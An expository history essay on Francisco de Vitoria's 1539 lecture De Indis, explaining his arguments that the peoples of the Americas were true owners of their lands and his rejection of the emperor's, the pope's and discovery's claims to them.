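# Vitoria and the Salamanca School on Indian Ownership and the Right of Commerce

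## Background: the conquest, Vitoria's lecture and its vocabulary

In January 1539 Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican friar who held the senior chair of theology at the University of Salamanca, gave a public lecture on Spain's rule in the Americas, now known as *De Indis* ("On the Indians"). Vitoria argued that the peoples of the Americas had been true owners of their lands, with true rulers, before the Spaniards came, and that neither pope nor emperor could give those lands away. He also argued that Spaniards had a right to travel among these peoples, trade with them and preach to them, and that persistent refusal could justify a war in which Spain might lawfully replace the native rulers. Later jurists drew on the lecture for theories of international law. Historians still disagree about whether Vitoria defended the Indians against conquest or gave the conquerors a better argument for it.

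Vitoria usually called these peoples *barbari*, barbarians. Most later writers on the debate have kept "Indians", which he gives as the common name.

### What Spain held in 1539, and on what ground

Columbus first landed in the Caribbean on 12 October 1492. By the time Vitoria spoke, Spaniards had ruled the larger Caribbean islands for a generation. Hernán Cortés had taken the Aztec capital in 1521, and Francisco Pizarro had invaded Peru. Pizarro's men carried out a massacre at Cajamarca, and in 1533 they killed the Inca ruler Atahualpa.

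The crown's official justification for the conquest was a grant from the pope. *Defending Empire*, by Pagden, recounts that in 1493 the Castilian monarchs hurried to obtain five bulls, or formal papal letters, from Alexander VI. These granted territorial rights over lands that Castile had discovered or was about to discover, unless another Christian prince already held them. Canon lawyers, the experts in church law, had long taught that the pope, as Christ's vicar, had secular as well as spiritual authority over every people, Christian or not, and so could grant a non-Christian people to a Christian king. Nicholas V had made a similar grant to Portugal in Africa in 1454. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed at Tordesillas to divide the globe along a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands.

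The popes and the two crowns were allotting places that no European had yet seen. Pagden observes that, on their assumptions, the inhabitants were only caretakers awaiting the true owners, and Spain could lawfully meet any resistance with force. Other European rulers scoffed at the donation, and Vitoria would deny that the lands were the pope's to give. The Spanish crown nevertheless kept the donation as its principal title, and still named it first in the law code it issued for the Indies in 1680.

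In 1513 the royal jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios used the papal donation as the basis for the *Requerimiento*, or "demand", a speech for Spaniards to read to Indians before attacking them. It stated that God had set St Peter over the whole human race, and that one of Peter's successors had given these islands and the mainland to the rulers of Castile. The listeners therefore had to accept the Church and the crown as their superiors and let priests preach. If they agreed, they would keep their families and lands, and nobody would force them to convert. If they refused, or maliciously delayed, the Spaniards would make war on them, enslave them and take their goods, and the deaths would be their own fault. The reader then asked a notary to certify that he had delivered the speech. Some commanders used no interpreter, and some had the text read to empty villages or from the deck of a ship.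 Even with a perfect translation, the threat would have been lawful only if the papal grant was, and people who had never heard of the pope would still have counted as rebels if they declined to recognise his grant.

In December 1511 Antonio de Montesinos, a Dominican like Vitoria, told the settlers of Hispaniola that they were living in mortal sin because of their cruelty to the Indians. King Ferdinand responded with a council at Burgos in 1512. Castilla Urbano (2020) notes in *The Salamanca School on Slavery* that the reforms of these years were meant to improve the government of the Indies without challenging the crown's control of them. Pope Paul III went further in June 1537, declaring in the bull *Sublimis Deus* that the Indians were fully human and had just title to their possessions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *School of Salamanca* credits this step partly to the influence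 of Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican critic of the conquest. Paul also threatened to excommunicate anyone who enslaved Indians, but Charles V, king of Castile and Holy Roman Emperor, objected, and the pope annulled the threat in June 1538, according to Hubeñak (2007) in *El fraile y el emperador*. Vitoria gave his lecture about six months later.

### Vitoria and the Salamanca school

Vitoria came from Burgos and was born, by various estimates, between about 1483 and 1492. He joined the Dominicans as a young man and spent some fourteen years in Paris, where several of his teachers were returning to the work of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican theologian. After taking his doctorate in 1522, he taught for three years at Valladolid, a favoured seat of the court and of the new Council of the Indies. In 1526 he won the chair at Salamanca that he held until his death on 12 August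 1546. He lectured there on Aquinas's *Summa theologiae*, against the university's statutes. The *Summa* has long questions on law, property, war and unbelief, so anyone who commented on it had to take a position on them. His convent, San Esteban, sent missionaries to America. In his last years his gout was so bad that students sometimes carried him to class.

In the narrow sense, the School of Salamanca means two or three generations of Vitoria's pupils. Domingo de Soto and Melchor Cano, who did not always agree with him about the Indies, are the best known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a wider sense that includes most Spanish scholastic theology down to the Jesuits Luis de Molina and Francisco Suárez, including some men who were never in Salamanca. These writers used Roman law constantly, but Pagden stresses that they were theologians, members of a faculty that thought itself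 superior to the jurists'. Much of their work was advice. Vitoria, for example, gave opinions on the Portuguese slave trade, clandestine marriages, and whether a seller could raise the price of corn after a poor harvest.

Vitoria received a request of this kind about the conquest of Peru. It concerned "compositions", settlements in which a man holding ill-gotten goods paid over part of them, with the Church's approval, and kept the rest with a clear conscience. On 8 November 1534 Vitoria wrote to his superior Miguel de Arcos, advising him to have nothing to do with the matter. The manuscript lacks the year, but Pagden (1991), in *Four Letters on Political Matters*, supplies 1534, which some scholars dispute, and connects the letter with the news of Cajamarca and of Atahualpa's death. Vitoria complained that when anyone condemned the returning conquerors harshly, some people ran to the pope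 and called him a schismatic, and others ran to the emperor and accused him of condemning the conquest. He insisted that the Indians were men, not monkeys. In the passages that Hubeñak prints, he says he would sooner have his tongue and hand wither than defend the conquerors, which he thought inhuman, though he expected others, even Dominicans, to acquit them and praise their killing and plunder. His tone is angrier than anywhere in the lecture, and the letter shows that he had made up his mind about the conduct of the Peruvian conquest years before he spoke in public about Spain's right to rule.

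### The lecture, its text and its date

A *relectio* was a lecture of about two hours that a Salamanca professor had to give once a year, outside term, on a subject from his ordinary course. The audience was larger and more mixed than his usual class. Thirteen of Vitoria's survive. On 18 June 1539 he followed *De Indis* with a companion lecture on the law of war.

Vitoria published neither lecture. The surviving texts derive from notes that students took as he dictated. Jacques Boyer, a Salamanca bookseller, brought out the first edition at Lyons in 1557, and the Dominican Alonso Muñoz, appalled by its misprints, produced a second at Salamanca in 1565. Muñoz had a fellow friar read Boyer's text aloud while he checked it against manuscripts. Some of the errors were serious. Herbert Wright, in the preface to his edition of *De Indis et de Ivre Belli Relectiones*, lists one in a sentence reporting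 the view that the barbarians had no dominion because they were always in mortal sin. Boyer's printer dropped four Latin words, which turned the sentence into a statement that they were not in mortal sin. Wright supposed that no manuscript remained, but one survives, copied by Juan de Heredia, and modern editors use it. Heredia put no title at the head of the lecture, and the familiar one was added by later hands and by the printers.

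The best single date for the lecture is January 1539. Pagden (1991), in *On the American Indians*, concludes that Vitoria wrote it for the academic session of 1537–8 but did not deliver it until January 1539, which explains why some writers give the earlier years. Castilla Urbano puts it at around 1 January 1539, and García-Gallo (1975), in the heading to his extracts from the *Relectio prior de Indis recenter inventis*, allows December 1538 or January 1539, so the uncertainty is a matter of days around the New Year. Older books repeat Wright's date of 1532. Wright added forty years to 1492 because Vitoria remarks in the opening paragraph that the Indians came under Spanish power forty years ago, but forty is a round number mentioned in passing.

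### Four terms

*Dominium* is rightful control. Latin writers used the word for both a farmer's ownership of his field and a king's authority over his realm, so Vitoria could ask in a single question whether the Indians had been true owners "in both private and public law". For the same reason, a sound argument that a whole people was incapable of dominium would show both that they did not own their fields and that their princes had no right to rule.

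A *title* is the legal ground on which someone may claim a thing or the right to rule. If a man is riding a horse he bought, he has possession of it, and the sale is his title. Spain plainly had possession of much of the Indies, and Vitoria wanted to know what its title was.

*Natural law* is the body of moral rules that people can know by reason and that bind everyone, Christian or not. For example, an Indian who had never seen a Bible or a Castilian statute could know as well as a Spaniard that a person may meet force with force.

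The *law of nations*, or *ius gentium*, is harder to define, and much of the later argument depends on it. Vitoria defined it as what natural reason has established among all peoples, adapting the *Institutes*, the emperor Justinian's textbook of Roman law. The Roman text has "among all men", and Wright regards the change as deliberate. One rule of the law of nations is that nobody may harm an ambassador. Vitoria held that this law either is natural law or derives from it, but in García-Gallo's extracts he adds that the consent of the greater part of the world is enough to make many of its rules binding, above all where they serve the common good. Reason and majority consent are different foundations, and the Indians had taken no part in forming any such consensus.

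### A settled question reopened

Vitoria's lecture *On the Indians Lately Discovered* (the title in the older English translation) took as its text Christ's command to teach and baptise all nations. The verse led him to ask whether Christians might baptise the children of unbelievers against their parents' wishes, and from that question he turned to the Indies. He promised three parts, on the right by which the Indians had come under Spanish rule, the crown's powers over them in civil matters, and the powers of crown and Church in religion. He delivered only the first. In it, Vitoria asks whether the Indians were owners before the Spaniards arrived, and answers that they were. He then rejects the titles to Spanish rule that Spaniards actually relied on, including the papal donation. Finally, he sets out titles that could be lawful, beginning with a right of "natural society and communication".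 He describes what would justify Spanish rule if certain things had happened, but for the most part leaves open whether they had.

Vitoria first had to explain why he was raising the matter at all. He considered the objection that the crown was in peaceful possession, and that Ferdinand and Isabella, who had been most Christian rulers, and Charles, who was a scrupulous one, had surely looked into it. On this view, no king could keep anything if he had to trace his title back to its origin whenever someone questioned it.

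Vitoria's reply rests on a rule for acting when in doubt. Nobody needs to deliberate about whether perjury is wrong, but when an act is doubtful, a person must consult those competent to judge it and follow their ruling. A merchant who makes a questionable contract without asking anyone sins even if the contract turns out to be lawful. If he asks and the wise approve, he is safe in conscience even if they are mistaken, because he has done all he could and his ignorance is "invincible", meaning that he can't be blamed for it. A king could rely on his advisers in the same way, but their approval would protect him only until someone of sufficient authority, or a sufficiently strong argument, gave him reason to doubt it.

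Vitoria found that reason in the news from America. He granted that one might at first presume all was well, since educated and upright men were in charge. "But then, when we hear of so many massacres", of innocent men plundered and princes driven from their thrones, there is ground for doubt. The massacres made it unreasonable to keep presuming that the experts were right, but he did not treat them as proof that Spain had no title, since an army with a just cause can still commit crimes.

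Vitoria said he would be glad if the wise had since settled even these doubts, but that it was not for jurists to settle them, or at least not for jurists alone. Human law binds only the people its makers govern. The Indians had not been subject to any Spanish or Roman lawgiver, so only divine law could decide their case, and jurists did not know enough of it. What the king and his servants could do without sin was also a question of conscience, and such questions belonged to priests. The argument from law assumes that the Indians were not already subjects, which Vitoria acknowledged he had yet to prove and which a defender of the papal donation would have denied.

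Vitoria's account of the earlier debate was not quite fair. He doubted that any theologian fit to judge so serious a question had ever been consulted, though a fellow Dominican, Matías de Paz, had written a treatise for the council of Burgos. Vitoria also said he had never seen anything written on the subject. Castilla Urbano finds this hard to believe, because Vitoria knew the works of John Mair well, and Mair, a Scottish theologian in Paris, had defended the conquest in print in 1510. Pagden remarks that Vitoria, though he thought the jurists unqualified, argued very much like a lawyer.

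### The emperor's letter of November 1539

At first the crown continued to treat Vitoria as a trusted expert. On 31 January 1539 Charles asked him and his colleagues to advise on doubts that the bishop of Mexico had raised about instructing and converting the Indians. He told Vitoria to pass anything that concerned government to the Council of the Indies. In April Charles asked him to choose twelve learned priests for Mexico.

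The tone changed on 10 November, when Charles wrote to the prior of San Esteban that he had learned certain masters of the house had been discussing, in sermons and *relectiones*, the crown's right to the Indies and the validity of the compositions made with papal authority. According to Hubeñak, Charles ordered the prior to make these men declare under oath when, where and before whom they had spoken and whether they had given out copies, and to hand all their writings to the king's envoy. The orders also barred anyone from preaching, disputing or printing anything further on the subject without express permission.

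Charles named no one, but Vitoria had given two such lectures that year. It is less certain what alarmed the court, because the lecture did offer Spain several possible titles. Castilla Urbano thinks the court objected less to the content than to theologians judging royal policy uninvited, and that if conscience came before law in the affairs of the Indies, the legal arguments that supported the crown's control were no longer enough. Hubeñak suspects that jurists and theologians were competing for influence over the king. Either reading is consistent with the king's later treatment of Vitoria, with whom he did not break. In 1541 the crown again asked for his opinion, this time on the baptism of Indian converts, and in 1545 he declined an invitation to the Council of Trent only because he was too ill to travel. He gave no further *relectio* on Spain's right to the Indies, and anyone without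 access to a student's copy could not read the lectures until Boyer's edition of 1557.

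## Why Vitoria held that the Indians owned their lands

Once Vitoria had shown that the question was open, he asked whether the Indians had been true owners, in private and in public law, before the Spaniards came. He began with the case against them. In Roman law a slave can own nothing, and whatever he acquires belongs to his master. Aristotle had taught that some people are slaves by nature, better fitted to serve than to rule, and anyone who accepted this could call the Indians the clearest example, since they seemed little different from brute animals. Under the *Digest*, Justinian's collection of Roman legal opinions, a slave may be without a master, and anyone may take a slave whose master has abandoned him, so the argument could apply even though the Indians had had no masters before 1492. On this reasoning, the Spaniards could take the Indians as unclaimed slaves and keep whatever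 they held.

Vitoria answered that the Indians had been in peaceable possession of their goods, both publicly and privately. A possessor counts as the owner until someone shows otherwise, so anyone who denied that the Indians were owners had to prove it. The crown's defenders had relied on the same presumption to support Spain's hold on the Indies, but the Indians had been in possession first.

Vitoria could think of only three grounds for rebutting the presumption that the Indians owned their lands: that they were sinners, that they were unbelievers, or that they lacked reason. He proves his case by ruling these out, so his proof would fail if he had overlooked another. He says only that there seems to be no other, though his list does cover what defenders of the conquest had been saying about the Indians themselves.

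### Dominium in the Salamanca classroom

Vitoria did not define dominium in the lecture because he had already done so at length in his ordinary course. Langella (2016), in *Il dominium in Francisco de Vitoria*, dates that treatment to the academic year 1535–36, when he reached Aquinas's question on restitution, the duty to give back what one has wrongly taken. What a conqueror must give back depends on who owned it, so Vitoria put a treatise on ownership before the question, as the Franciscan theologian Duns Scotus had done two centuries earlier. He used it to ask whether the Spaniards owed the Indians their lands.

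Much of Vitoria's vocabulary came from Paris, where he had studied. For Aquinas a right, or *ius*, was the just thing itself, what one person owes another. Vitoria kept this sense but added one from Jean Gerson, a French theologian of the early fifteenth century, who defined a right as a power or faculty that belongs to someone in accordance with right reason. He took this definition from Conrad Summenhart, a German who had organized Gerson's remarks into a system in a 1500 book on contracts. In *Dominion Rights*, Mäkinen (2020) traces the idea further back, to the English Franciscan William of Ockham, who called a right a lawful power of acting. Gerson's sense was more useful for asking what the Indians had possessed and whether Spain had robbed them of it, because it treats a right as something a person has and others can take from him.

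Besides a prince's authority and an owner's property, Vitoria recognised a third, broader sense of dominium, which covered any faculty of using a thing in accordance with the law. In this sense he followed Summenhart in treating dominium and right as the same. In the two narrower senses, a person can have a right without having dominium. A wife has a right in her husband without being his lord, and a man who has only the use of a field has a right in it without owning it.

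Vitoria also explained in the course how anyone came to own a particular field. God had given the earth to all human beings, so at first anyone could use anything as long as he harmed nobody. Scotus thought that God had revoked this arrangement after Adam's sin, because otherwise private property would break the natural law. Vitoria replied that natural law never changes, and that it had permitted common ownership without commanding it, so people were free to divide things among themselves by agreement. Langella reports that Vitoria thought they could do this without a formal treaty, if groups began to farm different stretches of land and left each other's alone.

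Vitoria held that once people had divided the land, it could change hands only by the will of the owner or the authority of a ruler. He concluded that Christians may not occupy the lands of unbelievers who are the true owners. On this account, the Indians had not needed a Christian or a Roman to divide America for them, because settling and farming it was enough. When Vitoria lectured in 1539, he already held that Spain could not simply occupy the Indians' land if they were its true owners, but he still had to prove that they were.

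### Sin

Some medieval writers had taught that nobody can have dominium without God's grace. John Wycliffe, the fourteenth-century English theologian, held that "no one is a civil owner, while he is in mortal sin", and the Council of Constance condemned the proposition. Vitoria found the same error in Richard FitzRalph, archbishop of Armagh, whom he calls Armachanus. FitzRalph reasoned that all dominium comes from God, and that God would not give it to people who disobey him, just as a king does not give towns and castles to rebels. Genesis also connects man's dominion over the animals with the image of God in him, and a sinner does not display that image. Anyone who accepted this could say that the Indians had owned nothing, because they had always been in mortal sin.

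Although the Church had already condemned the doctrine, Vitoria argued against it himself. He began by rejecting an argument for his own side from Jacques Almain, the most distinguished of John Mair's many pupils in Paris according to *Jacobo Almain y Francisco de Vitoria*. Almain imagined a starving man in mortal sin. The man has to eat, but if he cannot own bread, he must eat someone else's, so he sins whatever he does. Vitoria answered that a starving man may take another's bread, and that this man could also repent. He added that Wycliffe and FitzRalph seemed to be speaking only of civil dominium, which human law appears to create, not the natural dominium that a person has over his own acts and limbs.

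Vitoria's own first argument builds on this distinction. Natural dominium is even more plainly a gift from God than civil dominium, so if a man lost his house by offending God, he should also lose his natural right to defend his life. A sinner keeps that right, so he should keep his house too. Vitoria also cites scripture, where Solomon and Ahab sinned and were still kings, and David called Saul his lord while Saul was persecuting him. His other argument is that a bad priest can still consecrate the Eucharist. If sin does not remove spiritual power, it should not remove civil power, which has less to do with grace. This last argument works against FitzRalph, who accepted that a bad priest keeps his powers, but not against Wycliffe, who denied it.

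One of the eight arguments is that God, who tells people to obey their princes and not to take what belongs to others, is unlikely to have left them unsure who the princes and owners are. If title depended on the state of a man's soul, nobody could be sure of it, and a Castilian's title to his land would be as uncertain as a Mexican's.

In the argument that matters most for the rest of the proof, Vitoria accepts FitzRalph's premise that dominium rests on the image of God. But he says that man bears this image by nature, through his power of reasoning, so sin cannot remove it and sinners can still own property. The argument also makes reason the basis of ownership, which gave more weight to the charge that the Indians lacked reason.

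Wycliffe had been dead for a century and a half, and Castilla Urbano suspects that Vitoria was really thinking of the Protestants, although Vitoria hardly mentions Luther in the lecture. In earlier *relectiones* on civil power and on the power of the Church, Vitoria had rejected the idea that dominium depends on grace.

### Unbelief and the property of heretics

Vitoria took his argument about unbelief from Aquinas. Ownership rests on natural or human law, and unbelief destroys neither, so it does not destroy ownership. Vitoria also cited Scripture, which calls Pharaoh and Sennacherib kings. St Paul told Christians to obey their rulers when every ruler was a pagan. In the Book of Tobit, Tobias orders the return of a young goat because it was stolen from Gentiles, and it could not have been stolen if Gentiles owned nothing. Vitoria concluded that taking the goods of Muslims, Jews or other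 unbelievers because of their unbelief is theft or robbery, just as it would be if the victims were Christians.

A serious objection was that heretics forfeited their goods under church law by the very fact of their heresy, and other unbelievers could hardly be in a better position. Vitoria spent eleven of the section's twenty-four numbered paragraphs on this point. He found no such penalty in divine law, but human law did impose a harsh one. The confiscation dated from the day of the offence, even if the court condemned the heretic only after his death, and the treasury could then undo every sale he had made since the offence without repaying the buyers. But the treasury could seize nothing before the court had condemned him, and until then he remained the owner "in the forum of conscience", that is, before God and his confessor.

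Vitoria compared the heretic to a man who shipped arms to the Saracens or failed to pay customs duty on his goods. Such a man also incurred forfeiture by the act itself, yet nobody denied that in conscience he was still an owner. A heretic could therefore live off his property and give it away. He could not sell it where he was liable to prosecution, because the buyer might lose both the land and the price. He could sell it where there was no such danger, and a Catholic in Lutheran Germany could buy land from a heretic with a clear conscience.

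Under these rules, loss of property for unbelief is a penalty, which needs a law to impose it and a court to pass sentence. Even a baptised man who had abandoned the faith, and who was subject to the Church's courts, kept his land until they condemned him. The Indians had never held the faith, and no Christian court had had jurisdiction over them. Vitoria does not make this comparison explicitly, but he concludes that neither unbelief nor any other mortal sin prevented the Indians from being true owners, or entitled Christians to seize their goods and lands.

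### Who can suffer a wrong

The remaining argument against Indian ownership was that the Indians lacked reason. Vitoria first had to settle whether an owner needs reason, because Summenhart, whose definition of dominium he used, thought not. Summenhart argued that if dominium is the right to put a thing to one's own use, then animals have it over the grass, which God gives them for food in Genesis. In the same way, the stars have a right to shine, and the lion is king of the beasts. On this view the Indians would have been owners even if they had been as brutish as their enemies claimed. But this kind of ownership would have been useless to them, since nobody thinks a farmer robs the deer by cutting the grass.

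Vitoria replied that a being nobody can wrong has no rights, and therefore no dominium, since dominium is a right. Someone who keeps a wolf from its prey, or an ox from its pasture, does it no wrong, and someone who shuts a window does no wrong to the sun. If a stag owned the grass, taking it from the stag would be theft. Mäkinen points out that *iniuria* in these passages means a moral wrong, not a bodily injury. An ox can be hurt, but for Vitoria a man who hurts one wrongs at most its owner.

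Vitoria held that young children have dominium, even though they do not yet have the use of reason and St Paul says that an heir, as long as he is a child, is no different from a slave. Children can be wronged, he argued, so they have rights, and therefore dominium. The law also treated children as owners. A child can inherit, and an orphan's property does not belong to his guardian, so it must belong to the child.

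Vitoria had to explain why a child can suffer a wrong and an ox cannot, without assuming that the ox has no rights, which was what he was trying to prove. Part of his answer is Aquinas's doctrine that only rational creatures are masters of their own acts, because only they can choose, whereas an animal "is moved" by its nature. He also insisted that power is different from right, for otherwise a robber would have dominium over the man he is able to kill. But a baby is not master of its acts either, so Vitoria had to add that a child already bears the image of God and exists for its own sake, while an animal exists for the use of others. His test of whether a being can be wronged therefore depends on a prior view about what kind of being a human is. The argument was powerful for his listeners, who shared that view, because none of them would have said that a child cannot be wronged.

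The hardest case was a person of unsound mind who would never have the use of reason. Vitoria thought that even such a person seems able to have dominium, because he can suffer wrong and therefore has a right. He left it to the jurists to decide whether such a person could have *civil* dominium.

His caution here points to a weak step in the argument. Whoever can suffer a wrong has some right, but a right amounts to dominium only in the broadest of the senses he had taught in 1535. A man who has the use of a field but does not own it can still be wronged if someone drives him off it. The test therefore shows that a being can hold rights, but not that he owns a particular valley, still less that he rules it. To establish ownership and rule, Vitoria needed the Indians' peaceable possession and evidence that they had governments.

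### The evidence that the Indians reasoned

Vitoria could leave the case of the insane undecided because, as he said, the Indians were not insane. They had the use of reason "according to their kind". There was order in their affairs, with organised polities, definite marriage, magistrates, overlords, laws, workshops and a system of exchange, all of which require reason. They had a form of religion, and they made no mistakes about things that are evident to everyone else. He also argued more generally that God and nature do not fail to give most members of a species what it needs, and that what man most needs is reason, which would be pointless if people could never use it.

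Castilla Urbano notes that Aristotle himself had recognised civilised life by the items on the list, so anyone who called the Indians natural slaves on Aristotle's authority had to explain them away. He also thinks Vitoria must have known Cortés's second letter, which had circulated in Spain since 1522, or something very like it. The list fits the cities of Mexico better than the Caribbean islands that Mair had written about in 1510, but Vitoria does not distinguish between them. A critic could have accepted the evidence for the Mexicans and denied it for the islanders. Vitoria would still have had his argument about children, which does not require an owner to reason well.

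Vitoria attributed the Indians' apparent stupidity mostly to "a bad and barbarous upbringing", and remarked that many peasants in Spain differed little from brutes. The comparison made the supposed defect a matter of education rather than nature, and nobody in Castile thought that a peasant's ignorance allowed his neighbours to take his land. He therefore concluded that the Indians had held true dominium in public and private matters, just like Christians, and that nobody could despoil their princes or private persons on the ground that they were not true owners. Spaniards recognised the property of Muslims and Jews, whom Vitoria called persistent enemies of Christianity, and he thought it would be harsh to refuse the same recognition to people who had never done Christians any wrong.

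### Natural slavery

Vitoria still had to answer the argument with which he had begun, which had supporters of some standing. Mair had written that the islanders lived like beasts and were slaves by nature, so that the first to occupy their lands could justly rule them. Palacios Rubios, who wrote the *Requerimiento*, said in about 1514 that some Indians were so incapable of governing themselves that one could call them slaves in a broad sense.

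Vitoria said that people had misread Aristotle's claim that some people are natural slaves. In his view, civil law creates slavery in the proper sense, in which one person belongs to another, and nobody is in that condition by nature. By natural slaves, Aristotle meant people who are not clever enough to manage alone and do better under someone else's direction, as children do under their parents and (in Vitoria's example) a wife under her husband. He did not mean that anyone could seize their inheritance or sell them. Similarly, when he called the intelligent natural masters, he meant only that nature had equipped them to govern, not that they could take power over others because they were wiser. On this reading, even if the Indians were as dull as people alleged, they would still have dominium.

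Vitoria's reading of Aristotle is generous, since the *Politics* describes the natural slave as a human being who belongs to someone else. But it undermined the opposing argument, which depended on treating natural slaves as legal slaves. The Roman rule that a slave owns nothing applies to legal slaves. If a natural slave is only a person who would benefit from guidance, the rule does not apply to him, and the first person to find him cannot claim him as abandoned property.

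Vitoria then conceded that "some right to reduce them to subjection" might rest on this ground, and he promised to return to it. Near the end of the lecture he did, making a tentative case for Spanish guardianship over the Indians. Castilla Urbano concludes that, despite his effort, Vitoria never fully broke with natural slavery. The concession does not contradict his proof that the Indians owned their lands, since a ward still owns his property. But a guardian controls that property, so a people whose guardian arrived with an army might see little practical difference between keeping it and losing it.

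### What the proof secured

Vitoria's reasons apply to any claimant, including Portugal and France, not just to Castile. No one could treat inhabited America as land without an owner, or claim it because its people were idolaters or were less holy, less instructed in the faith or less intelligent than the claimant. The argument about children is the broadest, because it protects even owners who could not defend or explain their title.

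Añaños Meza (2013), in *La doctrina de los bienes comunes de Francisco de Vitoria*, thinks much less of Vitoria's recognition of the Indians. In her view he weakened it as he gave it, by saying that they reasoned in their own way, blaming their bad upbringing, and letting a softened version of natural slavery back in. She thinks he found only that they were capable of dominium, and made no general declaration of their humanity. On her reading, he needed that finding to explain how they could lose dominium and the Spaniards acquire it. The phrase "according to their kind" is weak evidence of how he felt about the Indians, and his private letter about Peru is much warmer. But she is right about the structure of the lecture. As soon as Vitoria has concluded that the Indians were true owners before the Spaniards came, he turns to the legal grounds on which Spain might have acquired both the people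 and the land.

Vitoria had shown that the Indians owned their lands "just like Christians", which is consistent with saying that they could lose them. A man who owns a house can sell it or give it away, and a court can take it from him as a punishment. Christian princes lost territory to one another by treaty, by inheritance and in what theologians accepted as just wars. If an Indian ruler could suffer a wrong, he could presumably commit one too, and would then be answerable for it like any other prince.

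As soon as Vitoria had finished his proof that the Indians were true owners, he conceded that an owner could still have a superior. A lord who truly owned his estate might have a king above him, and some kings had the emperor above them, so several people could have dominium over the same thing in different ways. The Indians might therefore be true owners and still be subjects of Charles V, if the emperor was lord of the whole world, or if the pope was and had passed his authority on to him.

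## The Spanish claims Vitoria rejected, discovery among them

Vitoria listed seven titles that Spaniards might claim to the Indies, and rejected them all, starting with the emperor's.

### The emperor as lord of the world

People called Charles V "lord of the world", as they had called Maximilian before him. Bartolus, a medieval commentator on Roman law, held that the emperor was the world's rightful lord, and in the *Digest* the emperor Antoninus calls himself lord of the earth. In Luke's Gospel, Augustus orders a census of all the world, and a Christian emperor should hardly have less authority than a pagan one. God would also have given the world the best form of government, which Aquinas thought was monarchy. In nature, too, one thing always governs, as the heart governs the body.

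Vitoria replied that authority over the world would have to come from natural, divine or human law, and that the emperor had it from none of them. Under natural law, he argued, people are free, except that fathers rule their children and husbands their wives. Scripture records no grant of the world to anyone. After the Flood, families spread out and divided it, much as Abram and Lot divided the land between them. Some said that Christ had been temporal lord of the world and had left the emperor as his deputy, but Christ said that his kingdom was not of this world, and the Bible does not mention his appointing a deputy to rule it. Human law could not make the emperor lord of the world, because a law binds only people already subject to the lawmaker. Vitoria added that France and Spain were not subject to the emperor, which made it hard for a Castilian to argue that Mexico was.

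Domingo de Soto had already attacked the claim on historical grounds in a *relectio* of 1534. As *Defending Empire* recounts, Soto pointed out that, according to their own historians, the Romans had left many nations unconquered, and that their fame had never reached the Antipodes. They could not have passed on to later emperors what they had never held, so the objection holds even if Charles was the true heir of Augustus. In a passage that *Acquiring Empire by Law* (2010) prints, Soto says that the Romans could no more have passed on such a title than the French could make a king of Spain.

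Vitoria then supposed, for the sake of argument, that the emperor was lord of the world. Even the emperor's supporters gave him only jurisdiction over it, not ownership. The emperor could not give away towns or estates as he pleased, or turn whole provinces to his own use, so his lordship would not have entitled him to depose the Indian rulers and take their lands.

### The pope's grant

The papal donation was a more serious claim because it was the crown's principal title. The bull of 3 May 1493, which Couto and Montes D'Oca print in *Francisco de Vitoria*, gave Castile the new lands, with their cities, villages, rights and jurisdictions.

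Canon lawyers had disagreed for nearly three centuries about whether a pope could dispossess unbelievers. *Doctrines of Discovery* (Lind, 2020) traces the dispute to Pope Innocent IV and his pupil Hostiensis. Innocent held that ownership is a natural right of all people, so Christians could not take unbelievers' land merely because they were unbelievers. Hostiensis replied that unbelievers had lost their property and their right to rule when Christ came, and that the pope could dispossess them at will. Innocent's view prevailed at the Council of Constance, but it offered the Indians only limited protection, because he still thought the pope had authority over every people in law, if not in fact, and could send armies against those who broke natural law or kept missionaries out.

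Vitoria therefore had to deny the pope's jurisdiction itself. His opponents conceded that the pope has no spiritual jurisdiction over unbelievers. The pope cannot excommunicate them or apply the Church's marriage rules to them, and St Paul had asked, "what have I to do to judge them also that are without?" Vitoria argued that if the pope had no power over the Indians in religion, which was his proper business, he could hardly have it over their lands. He added that even a pope who was temporal lord of the world could not give that lordship to a king. It would belong to the papal office, so his successor, who would have equal power, could cancel the gift.

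Vitoria allowed the pope only the temporal power he needed for spiritual ends. He argued that civil government aims at happiness in this life and the Church at happiness in the next, and that whoever is responsible for the higher end may direct those who serve the lower. The pope could therefore override a civil law that led people into sin, as popes had done with rules that let a man gain title to property through long possession even if he knew it was not his. He could also judge a quarrel between Christian princes who were about to go to war, and sometimes depose a king. Couto and Montes D'Oca place this view between papal supremacy and a complete separation of the two powers.

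The pope's power to act in temporal matters for spiritual ends was considerable among Christians. Vitoria concluded that it gave the pope no temporal authority over the Indians, because he had no spiritual authority over them for it to serve. But preaching to the Indians was also a spiritual end, and later in the lecture Vitoria used the same principle to argue that the pope could reserve the American mission, and even trade, for Spain.

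The *Requerimiento* had treated refusal to recognise the pope's lordship as a reason for war. Vitoria called this absurd. His opponents agreed that nobody could make war on the Indians for rejecting Christ, yet would make war on them for rejecting his vicar, whose lordship was even harder to prove by natural reason. No unbelievers recognised the pope as their lord, so if refusal were enough to forfeit land, Christians could dispossess them all, which even the pope's defenders denied. Vitoria concluded that the Spaniards had no right to occupy the Indians' lands when they first sailed there.

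### Discovery

According to Vitoria, discovery was at first the only title anyone claimed, and Columbus set sail with no other. The title rested on the Roman rule of first occupation. In the *Institutes*, as quoted in *Acquiring Empire by Law*, the rule gives wild beasts, birds and fish to whoever catches them, because "natural reason gives to the first occupant that which had no previous owner." Vitoria accepted that the same rule applied to deserted land. Spaniards who found and settled an uninhabited island would own it, and they had been the first to discover and occupy the provinces of the Indies.

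Vitoria said he needed to say little about the title of discovery because he had already refuted it. The law of nations gives the first occupant what belongs to nobody, but the Indies belonged to the Indians, both publicly and privately. Discovery alone therefore gave no more support to seizing the Indies than "if it had been they who had discovered us."

The comparison works because discovery is relative to the discoverer. In 1492 Spaniards and the people of the Caribbean were new to each other. If a fleet from Hispaniola had landed at Cádiz, nobody in Castile would have thought its crew owned Andalusia, even though they were the first of their people to see it. To argue that discovery gave ownership only to Europeans, a Spaniard would have needed some relevant difference between the two peoples, such as faith, morals or intelligence. Vitoria had already shown that none of these prevented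 the Indians from being owners.

*Acquiring Empire by Law* points out that Vitoria's argument covers sovereignty as well as private property. His evidence that the Indians had magistrates and overlords shows that they already had rulers. A defender of the conquest therefore could not use it to grant that individual Indians owned their fields but still claim that Spain could take sovereignty because nobody held it.

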